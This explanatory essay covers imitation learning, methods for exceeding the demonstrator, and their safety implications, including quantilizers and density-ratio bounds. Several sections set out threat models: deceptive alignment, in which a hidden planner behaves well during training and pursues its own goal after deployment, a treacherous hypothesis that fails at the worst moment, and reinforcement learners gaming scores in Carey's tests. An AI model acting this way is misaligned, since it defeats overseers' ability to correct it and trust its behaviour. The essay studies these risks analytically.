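# Exceeding the Demonstrator in Imitation Learning by Filtering, Return-Conditioning, Reward Extrapolation and Denoising

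## What does it mean to exceed the demonstrator?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying recorded behavior from a person or system, called the demonstrator. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", even though it need not be skilled. Engineers use imitation when showing a task is easier than writing down a formula for success, as with driving a car or grasping an object with a robot hand. A language model's basic training, predicting the next word of human text, has the same mathematical form, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

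An imitation learner normally ends up about as good as its demonstrator, or somewhat worse. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats this as part of the design, because the aim is to replicate a behavior. It treats methods that try to improve on the behavior as exceptions that need an additional mechanism. These mechanisms differ in where the improvement comes from and in what "better than the demonstrator" means.

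### A chess program trained on club players

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presented a chess program called Maia. Its makers took games from Lichess, an online chess site where every player has a rating. Ratings rise with wins, fall with losses and average about 1500. They sorted the games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and for each band trained a separate neural network on 12 million games to predict the next human move. Maia plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability, without looking ahead.

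A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For Maia, the situation is the board together with the last six moves by each side, and the actions are the legal moves. An *attempt*, which technical papers call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of situations and actions from start to end, such as one game of chess. A *reward* is a number that records how well a step went, and the *return* is the total reward over one attempt. In chess all the reward comes at the end, say 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so a policy's average return is its average score per game.

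*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by shifting probability toward the actions that led to more reward. Leela, an open-source program, learns this way by playing against itself. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 12 million games are enough to take it from random moves to superhuman strength. From the same number of human games, Maia, which borrows Leela's network design, learns to imitate a club player fairly well. Leela learns from the results of its games, while Maia is trained to predict the move a person actually played, whether or not it was good.

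### Why a perfect copy only ties

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioral cloning*, which treats the whole problem as prediction of the demonstrator's next action. Training searches for the policy π with the smallest loss

$$L(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

where *i* counts the *n* recorded attempts, *t* counts the *H* steps in each, *s* is the situation and *a* is the action that the demonstrator took in it. In words: look up the probability that the policy gave to each recorded action, take the logarithm of its inverse as a penalty, and add up the penalties. An action that the policy considered certain costs nothing. One to which it gave an even chance costs 0.69, and one to which it gave a chance of 1 in 100 costs 4.6.

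This loss has no term for the quality of a move. Suppose that 70 of 100 players in some position make a sound capture and the other 30 blunder. The policy that minimizes the loss gives the capture a probability of 0.7 and the blunder 0.3, for an average penalty of 0.61 per move. A policy that played the capture 90 percent of the time would win more games, but its average penalty would be 0.76. Training therefore discourages a policy from doing better than the demonstrator just as it discourages it from doing worse. Maia, for example, learns people's mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

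A perfect copy has the same average return as its demonstrator. It gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does in every situation, so it produces each possible attempt as often as the demonstrator does. This holds for any reward, including rewards that nobody wrote down.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that exactly imitates a pool of demonstrators can never beat the best of them. The proof covers a single decision in which each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the answer. The model's probability for each answer is then the mean of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected reward is the mean of their expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

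### Why an imperfect copy usually does worse

In practice, imitation is imperfect. The most accurate predictor of human chess moves in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is a successor of Maia that predicts the move actually played 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia models on the same test. The remaining 43 percent overstates the error, because players of equal strength choose different moves in the same position. Even a flawless policy would predict the right move only as often as players choose the most popular one. Some of the misses are still real errors, because nearly every chess position is new after about fifteen moves, and the network has to predict what people would do from similar positions.

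In tasks with many steps, small errors can grow, a problem called *compounding error*. A car that drifts toward the edge of the road is in a situation that a careful driver never entered, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover, and the next error becomes more likely. If the learner departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε at each of *H* steps, each worth at most one point, and each error affects only the step on which it occurs, the expected loss is about ε*H*. In the worst case, however, one error ruins every remaining step. With *H* chances to err and up to *H* points lost each time, the expected loss can then reach the order of ε*H*². For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 100 steps, the first formula gives a loss of 0.1 points out of 100 and the second gives 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits the quadratic bound to a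 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, and shows that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions, even one that may consult the demonstrator during training.

Foster and colleagues prove that for behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, the shortfall need not grow with the number of steps. This holds if the total return stays within a fixed range, the same network acts at every step, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer attempts did not make the imitator fall further behind. For demonstrators who vary their choices, as people do, the guarantee is weaker, and the error shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate.

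The condition about what the network can represent is hard to meet in chess. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million fast games, with the players' ratings as an input, and had it try to match the level of its human opponents on Lichess. Allie performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Adding a modest search through possible continuations raised the second figure to 2528. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that moves without searching seems unable to reproduce the results of that calculation, however many of their games it has seen. Since search closed the gap, compounding error is probably not its main cause.

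### Three bars to clear

A claim that a learner "exceeds its demonstrator" can refer to any of three performance thresholds, which may differ widely. Suppose two demonstrators each play an arcade game three times. Ann scores 100, 300 and 800, an average of 400. Ben scores 500, 600 and 700, an average of 600.

A learner that averages 550 has beaten the *average demonstrator*, whose level is 500, but would still lose to Ben. A learner that averages 700 has beaten the *best demonstrator*, which is what Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mean by "transcendence". They capped the ratings in their chess data so that any rating above the cap would be better than every player the model learned from. To beat the *best single attempt*, the learner would have to average more than 800, a score Ann reached only once.

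The bars are not always distinct, and some cannot be exceeded. With only one demonstrator, the average and the best demonstrator are the same person. In chess the best recorded attempt is a win, and no policy can average more than one win per game, so no policy can exceed the best single attempt. Ann's 800 may also be partly due to lucky events in the game. Russo observes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) that a learner can imitate the actions in a successful attempt but cannot re-create the luck, so a program that copied everything Ann did that day might average 600.

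### Where the extra performance could come from

An imitation learner can avoid some of its demonstrators' errors, even without a reward, by consistently doing what they do most often. Agreement among demonstrators is a clue to quality, because people who know the right move agree on it, while people who go wrong often do so in different ways. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a "ceiling", on the grounds that a learner with no reward or other correcting signal has no way to improve. That is right for an exact copy of the demonstrators, but too strong as a general claim.

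Four families of methods draw on three sources of extra performance. The first is consistency. The second is selecting the attempts that went well, using a score from a person or a program. The third, and most ambitious, is inferring the goal behind the demonstrations and optimizing it directly.

- *Denoising* removes a demonstrator's inconsistent errors by favoring the most common actions. The usual tool is a setting called temperature, which shifts probability from rare actions to common ones as the user lowers it, until the policy always takes the likeliest action.
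- *Filtering* keeps the attempts with the highest scores and discards the others. In *best-of-n* the system draws *n* attempts from the finished imitator (the *base policy*) and uses only the top one, while in *success conditioning* the developers train a new policy to imitate only the attempts that succeeded.
- *Return-conditioning* trains a policy on good and bad attempts alike, with the return that followed as an extra input. The user then enters a high return, and the policy produces the actions that it associates with such a result.
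- *Reward extrapolation* starts from demonstrations in order of quality, learns a reward that agrees with the ranking, and optimizes that reward by reinforcement learning. The ranking is needed because earlier ways of inferring a reward, as Brown, Goo and colleagues argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), look for one under which the demonstrator already appears nearly optimal.

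Maia belongs partly to the first family because it always plays the most likely move instead of sampling moves according to their probabilities. Its makers compare playing against it to playing against a committee.

Denoising aims to beat the best demonstrator. Filtering aims to consistently match the demonstrator's good attempts, which should beat the average demonstrator and may beat the best one. It can approach the best single attempt but exceeds it only by chance. Return-conditioning has much the same target as long as the user requests a return that occurs in the data. The user can request a higher return, but no recorded attempt shows how to achieve it. Only reward extrapolation aims to beat the best single attempt, because a learned reward can assign a high value to behavior that nobody demonstrated.

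That last possibility also makes the subject a matter of safety. Part of the case for imitating people is that a program that acts as they do will seldom do something they never would. You can't tell from a score alone whether a method preserves this property, because a program can match a person's results without acting as that person does. For example, the standard way to give amateurs an even game against Stockfish, a very strong conventional engine, is to limit how far it looks ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested such weakened versions, their moves matched human moves only 33 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 53 percent for Maia.

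The same is true above the demonstrator's level. One learner might gain 200 rating points by playing ordinary human moves more reliably, and another might gain the same 200 by playing moves that no club player would consider. For each of the four families, the question is whether the gain undermines the reason for imitating people in the first place. The test is how much the method raises the probability of actions that the demonstrator would almost never have taken.

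## What safety does faithful imitation offer?

The safety case for imitation rests on things that people have never done. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced program that learns to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would then accept human extinction.
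3. A program that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, and an advanced imitator should come close.

If this is right, better imitation makes a catastrophe less likely. Cohen and Hutter think the opposite is true of reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because training makes these agents as competent as possible, whether or not they resemble people. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict such agents without putting the same burdens on imitators.

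Matthew Barnett objected to step 1 in a discussion that Grilo (2024) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument for it is weak. He points out that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with that ability. Grilo replied that few people would keep taking risks for more power once they were rich, and that people gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too. Barnett was not persuaded, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people were willing to take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. He expects imitators to be safe mainly because they won't be very powerful.

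If Barnett is right, part of the safety of imitation comes from the demonstrator's limited ability, and any method for exceeding the demonstrator weakens that part.

### Could planning be the simplest way to predict people?

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator of people might be dangerous, including one from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger argues that because people plan, a flexible program that learns to predict their decisions should learn something like human planning, but probably won't get the details exactly right. For example, a person may look only a limited distance ahead, while the program learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could have reasons to seek power that the person never had. Krueger is unsure how much this matters. He allows that the errors may be fairly harmless and that developers could rule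 out planning-like programs from the start.

As Cohen and Hutter present the argument, learning methods favor simple explanations, and "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would". They reply that the simpler explanation does not fit the records of human behavior, because no person has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make success more certain. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper does not do that.

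A rough calculation shows how quickly evidence can outweigh simplicity. Suppose the unlimited planner takes ten fewer bits to describe than the human one, so a learner that favors short descriptions starts by giving it 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight. Each time people take an action with probability 0.5 under human planning and 0.05 under unlimited planning, that ratio falls by a factor of ten. After four such actions, the human planner is about ten times as likely as the unlimited one.

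This works only where the two planners would act differently. A clerk with no ambitions and a clerk waiting for a chance to seize power might fill in the same forms for years, and no one could tell from the records which of them the program was copying. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strongest when the records cover many kinds of situation, including some in which people passed up a chance to gain power.

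The calculation also assumes a learner that compares complete explanations. A neural network changes gradually, and it might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning. Further training should correct the error, so the danger would be greatest for a network that acts while it is still learning.

### Could a subroutine pursue its own ends?

Three more arguments concern a part of the program that pursues a goal by means the demonstrator would never use. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. As Cohen and Hutter restate his 2008 argument, accurate prediction requires deciding where to direct attention. Whatever makes those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and it could predict better if it had all the world's resources. In 2023 he added that a program able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan.

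Cohen and Hutter answer the later argument by distinguishing a plan from its execution. Suppose an imitator has to predict what a businesswoman will do to get computers manufactured. A planning subroutine inside it might compute which emails she would send and which payments she would make. The subroutine only writes values to the computer's memory, and nothing inside the imitator sends the emails. The plan would be dangerous only if the subroutine used those values themselves to affect the world, which predicting people does not require.

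Their answer to the 2008 argument is similar. The part that directs attention needs to represent how its choices affect the current prediction. It doesn't need a more complicated account of how those choices might affect the outside world, and it has never observed such an effect before the prediction was complete.

Hubinger and four colleagues described a more elaborate possibility, called *deceptive alignment*, in 2019. Training might produce a network that contains a planner (a *mesa-optimizer*) with an unrelated goal. If this planner represented the fact that bad predictions lead to changes in the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), it could predict people accurately throughout training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal after deployment. The network's training loss could be as low as a faithful imitator's.

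Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 examples concern reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons to doubt that the argument applies to imitators. One is that the planner does not need to represent a world that lasts beyond the current prediction. This is plausible for behavioral cloning, where the next situation comes from the recording regardless of what the network predicted. It is less plausible for an imitator that keeps learning while it acts, because it can observe the effects of its own actions.

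The other reason is that the planner would do no useful work. Some other part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and the planner merely approves the result, so they argue that training should put the planner's parameters to better use. They don't call this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and the same parameters might serve both parts.

These replies depend on the idea that a treacherous program is more complicated than an honest one. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objects that nobody knows how to prove this. The same dispute appears in the comments on Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Cohen reasoned that a treacherous program has to work out what the human would do and then also decide when to deviate, so a program that does only the first part should be simpler. A commenter replied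 that a short program can write and run a longer one. A planner might therefore have a short description and still work out the lengthy details of human behavior. Neither side could show which kind of program is simpler.

The two remaining arguments depend less on planning inside the network. In 2022, Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text that takes itself to be a character in a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a conquest without knowing how to carry one out, so a faithful imitation of the author would lack that knowledge too. Their reply again makes safety depend on the demonstrator's limits.

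Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2016 that a very general predictor's hypotheses might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. This hypothesis would predict correctly until the beings made a deliberate error, timed to serve their interests. He considers this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would give more weight to a simpler hypothesis that generates the same data without the beings. If they are wrong, the predictor needs some protection against a hypothesis that has a perfect record but fails at the worst moment.

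### An imitator that asks for help

Ordinary behavioral cloning offers little protection of this kind, even when nothing inside the network is hostile. Its loss hardly depends on the probability the policy gives to very rare actions. If the demonstrator never took some destructive action in a million recorded steps, a policy that gives that action a one-in-a-million chance at every step incurs a total extra penalty of about 1, the same as for giving a single recorded action a probability of 0.37. The recordings can't show whether the demonstrator's true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion.

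Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that handles such uncertainty by deferring to the demonstrator. At every step, it either acts or leaves the choice to the demonstrator, and it learns from the steps on which the demonstrator acts. Training never ends, and the environment never resets, so a mistake can be permanent.

The program starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete policy that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each one a weight. The list can be infinite. It could contain every program that computes a policy within a certain time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. The imitator then repeats four operations:

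1. After each action by the demonstrator, it multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. It ranks the hypotheses and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
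4. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

In symbols, with *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action and Π^α for the kept hypotheses, the imitator's own probability for an action and its probability θ of asking are

$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}}\pi'(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_{a}\pi^{i}(a\mid h)$$

Suppose a car can brake or swerve. One hypothesis gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. If we add a third hypothesis, under which the driver would certainly swerve, the lowest probability for braking falls to 0, the one for swerving stays at 0.3, and the imitator asks for help 70 percent of the time. A treacherous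 hypothesis can therefore make the imitator ask for help more often, but it can't make the imitator swerve more often on its own.

As long as the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action itself. Counting the steps it hands over to the demonstrator, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, and so at most double. These factors multiply over many steps, so a long-run guarantee holds only if requests for help become rare.

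Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. If *w* is the initial weight of the correct hypothesis and |*A*| is the number of possible actions, then on average

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\;\le\; s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

An infinite sum can stay below a fixed number only if its terms shrink toward zero, so the requests become less and less frequent, though they may never stop. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the correct hypothesis also stays among those kept forever.

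Their main result concerns any event that would have had a small probability *p* over the first *t* steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the correct hypothesis is still among those kept is at most

$$\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^{2}s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

This bound approaches zero as *p* does. The result covers every event that the demonstrator would have made unlikely, so it does not require a list of dangerous events.

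But the bound falls very slowly as the event gets rarer. With two actions, α = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, it exceeds 1 even for a single step unless the event is rarer than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so it rules out nothing of practical interest. The program also has a chance of up to α/*w*, or 10 percent here, of dropping the correct hypothesis. Making α ten times smaller cuts that limit tenfold but raises *s* a thousandfold.

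The imitator did much better in a small test. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each client quits if there is strong evidence that the choices no longer match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

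That test was designed to meet the theorem's assumptions. The correct policy was on the list, a demonstrator was always available, and the clients responded the same way whoever made the choice. Cohen and colleagues concede that no list is likely to contain an exact model of a real person, and they give no general method for choosing α. A computer could in principle run the procedure with a suitable time limit on the hypotheses, but tracking so many programs is far from practical.

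A commenter on Cohen's 2021 post estimated that the correct model of a person might start with a weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. In the worst case, the number of requests is proportional to the inverse of that weight, which would make it impossibly large. Cohen expects most wrong hypotheses to fail early, after which the number would depend on the weight of the treacherous hypotheses relative to the correct one. The commenter thought a treacherous model could well be 100 bits shorter than the correct one, which might mean on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ requests. The theorem therefore leaves the dispute about simplicity open, but the dispute now concerns how many times the program has to ask rather than a possible catastrophe.

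An imitator's ability to ask for help matters for later attempts to improve on it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping a reinforcement learner close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator is an unreliable safeguard, and proposes an alternative that builds on the imitator that asks for help.

### Two safety properties and their limits

Faithful imitation has two distinct safety properties. First, *unlikely events stay unlikely*. If the demonstrator would almost never do something, the imitator will almost never do it either. Second, *no score rewards harmful means*. Training favors an action because the demonstrator took it, so an action does not become more common merely because it works.

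A bookkeeping program that perfectly copied accountants who falsify one ledger in 100,000 would falsify ledgers at the same rate. If developers instead rewarded the program whenever the books balanced, falsifying an entry would earn as much as finding the error, and training could make fraud common. A program can also lose only one of the two properties, the rarity of fraud or the absence of a training incentive for it. An inaccurate copy might enter false figures more often than the accountants did, although nothing in its training favored fraud. A program trained to maximize a score might still rarely commit fraud if its developers let the score influence it only slightly.

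Both properties are relative to the demonstrator. If customers use the perfect copy for a million ledgers a day, it will falsify about ten of them. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns extinction, whereas people often commit fraud.

Imitation also offers no safety if the demonstrator is bad. In the same forum discussion as Barnett, Geoffrey Miller objected that some extremists want mass death, and that a program that imitated them could threaten humanity. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models. That may be true, but the protection would then come from who controls the technology rather than from imitation.

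Decent demonstrators may also behave badly in conditions they have never faced. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post about this approach, worried that neither people nor imitations of them would be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed would probably ask for help then, but this is useful only if the person it asks knows what to do.

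## How can a departure from imitation be measured?

Every method for beating the demonstrator makes some behavior more common than it was under the base policy, which is usually the plain imitator. Rare harmful actions may be among the things that become more common. The most direct way to keep track of them is the *density ratio*, which compares how likely the same attempt is under two policies. If π₀ is the base policy, π is the new one and *x* is an attempt, the ratio is

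$$r(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

A ratio of 3 means that the new policy produces that attempt three times as often.

Suppose that no attempt has a ratio above some number *k*. An event *E*, such as "the program deletes the backups", is a set of attempts, and its probability is the sum of theirs. If the event has probability *p* under the base policy, then

$$\pi(E)=\sum_{x\in E}\pi(x)\;\le\;\sum_{x\in E}k\,\pi_0(x)=kp$$

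If the base policy deletes the backups once in a million attempts and *k* is 100, the new policy deletes them at most once in 10,000. The inequality holds for every event with the same *k*. It also implies that average harm can grow at most *k*-fold, for any harm score that is never negative.

The ratio must cover whole attempts, because the ratios for single steps multiply. A policy that makes each of 1,000 actions 1 percent more likely makes the whole sequence about 21,000 times more likely.

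### Why an average distance can hide a rare action

Some methods come with a known limit on the density ratio. Best-of-*n*, for example, never makes an attempt more than *n* times likelier. Reinforcement learning has no such limit built in, and developers of language models commonly add a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the base policy instead. A less common choice is the *chi-squared divergence*. Their definitions are

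$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},\qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-1\right)^{2}$$

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over attempts produced by the new policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, equal to about 1.44 bits. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 over attempts produced by the base policy. Both are zero when the policies are identical.

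Here is what the three measures make of some simple changes, each to the probability of a single action:

| Change in one action's probability | Density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 55% | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 1 |
| From 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

KL divergence can be nearly the same for a driver who starts braking slightly more often and a bookkeeper who starts committing fraud a thousand times as often. The logarithm turns the ratio of 1,000 into 6.9, and the average weights this figure by the probability of fraud under the new policy, which is still only 0.001.

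The same weakness appears if we limit each measure and calculate how likely a rare event could become. Suppose an event happens once in a million attempts under the base policy. If no density ratio exceeds 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1, the event stays below three in a million. A chi-squared divergence of at most 1 allows it to reach about one in 1,000. A KL divergence of at most 1 nat allows it to reach 9.5 percent, and 13.8 nats are enough to make it certain. In general, making an event of probability *p* certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/*p*) and a chi-squared divergence of at least 1/*p* − 1.

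*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared divergence for training language models on a fixed set of data, for two reasons. First, chi-squared divergence is always large when KL divergence is large, but it can also be large when KL divergence is not. Second, training relies on a learned score that is accurate mainly for the kind of output the base policy produces, and chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, measures how well that accuracy carries over to a new policy.

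How much harm a policy can do at a small KL divergence also depends on the errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are only uncommon. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, and an attempt's score is too high by more than *M* points with probability 1/*M*². A policy could then make one attempt in 1,000 the kind whose score is too high by at least a million points. This would raise its average score by at least 1,000 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, while 99.9 percent of its attempts were no better than before. If the probability of such an error instead shrank exponentially, as *e*^(−*M*), raising the average by 1,000 points would require a divergence of nearly 1,000 nats.

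Kwa and colleagues prove that when a score has heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base policy. When they measured the errors of existing learned scores, the tails appeared light. They expect that future scores may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

If the base policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, any policy that takes the action has infinite KL divergence from it, so any finite limit on KL divergence rules the action out. Some other distances don't have this property. For example, a policy could take a formerly impossible action 1 percent of the time and still have a *total variation distance* (the largest change in the probability of any event) of only 0.01 from the base policy.

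### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around the density ratio in a paper presented in 2016. Her *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's actions by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Each action in that fraction keeps its probability relative to the others there:

$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

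An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as *q* approaches zero it always takes the best action that the base policy could take. An "action" here can be a complete plan.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. In the examples from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times.

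Suppose that 0.1 percent of the base policy's plans end in catastrophe, and *q* is 1 percent. The bound is then 0.1 percent times 100, or 10 percent. The risk reaches this bound if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1 percent, because catastrophic plans then make up a tenth of that group. If catastrophe is unrelated to the score, the risk stays at 0.1 percent, and if all catastrophic plans score below the top 1 percent, it falls to zero. At *q* = 0.1 percent the bound is 100 percent, which offers no protection. A quantilizer is therefore useful only if the base policy's catastrophe rate is well below *q*.

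Among all policies that respect the same limit on the density ratio, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Each action can receive at most 1/*q* times its original probability, so the expected score is maximized by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum and moving down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. The limit suits a designer who has no idea which actions are harmful, because in the worst case all the harm lies in the action whose probability grew by the largest factor.

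Taylor's design also addresses a problem with agents that look for a "good enough" plan. Such an agent might build a second agent that maximizes the score without restraint, because that plan would be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan as long as people would almost never carry it out.

MIRI lists two situations in which quantilizers do badly. The first is when an agent makes a series of decisions. If it picks from the top half of actions at each of ten decisions, it can make a sequence of actions up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once would keep the factor at 2, but the agent would have to compare complete plans. The second is when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. The base policy may do well on average because these effects cancel out, but a quantilizer could lose the benefits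 and multiply the harms.

### When a partial departure is worth the risk

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) focuses on the second of these problems. Carey splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. The designer knows only that the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' true performance by at most some amount *h* on average. This assumption reflects the idea that a good teacher may forget to mention a rule but will normally follow it. Carey then asks which policy has the best guaranteed performance.

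The answer depends on what the score might have missed. If it can miss harms of any size but no benefits, the quantilizer's guarantee is its average score minus *h*/*q*. Suppose demonstrators average 50 points and lose 1 to hidden harms, while their top 10 percent average 70, and the highest possible score belongs to an action worth 100 that no demonstrator ever took. The guarantees are then as follows:

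| What the score may leave out | Imitation | Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | Highest-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | 49 | 60 | none |
| Harms of up to 20 points, benefits of any size | 49 | 50 | 80 |
| Harms and benefits of any size | 49 | none | none |

In the top row, the quantilizer does better than imitation, but a stricter one might not. If the top 1 percent averaged 85 points, the guarantee would be 85 − 100 = −15, far worse than imitation.

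In the middle row, the hidden benefits may all belong to actions that the quantilizer has dropped, so it may incur the full 20 points of harm. Any quantilizer with *q* below 1 carries that risk, so the designer should either optimize fully or just imitate. In the bottom row, where neither harm nor benefit is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. This row seems closest to a program that acts freely in the world, where an action can have large unforeseen harms and benefits. Quantilization looks better suited to a narrow task in which doing slightly better than a person is enough.

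Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the score could be raised without doing the intended task. The first rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the goal was to drive to a finish line. The second rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the goal was to hop. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earns points indefinitely. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 attempts respectively, and the quantilizers learned to copy the highest-scoring ones.

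Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in every environment, but Carey found that they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only at *q* = 1 percent. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where the method would work. Small samples may partly explain this, since 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games.

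### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

Some critics object that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a few bits of choice. Suppose we draw 1/*q* options from the base policy and take the best. The result will be about as good as a quantilizer's, and naming one option out of 1/*q* takes log₂(1/*q*) bits. For *q* = 1 percent that is 6.6 bits, and for one in a million it is 20. The critics argue that if a very capable program could do damage through a 20-bit channel, then a quantilizer with *q* of one in a million could do the same damage.

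The equivalence is roughly correct, and it shows that all of quantilization's safety comes from the base policy. If the base policy sends random commands to a robot's motors, the robot will almost always just twitch on the floor. Getting it to make coffee might take hundreds of bits of selection, and that much selection could just as easily produce harm. If the base policy copies people who make coffee half the time, one or two bits are enough to make it reliably.

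The guarantee still has value despite this objection, because the harm from a few bits of selection depends on the options being selected from. Suppose people would carry out some catastrophic plan with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of their plans would do so with probability at most one in 11 billion. This selection amounts to 6.6 bits, which leaves more than 33 of the original 40 bits of protection.

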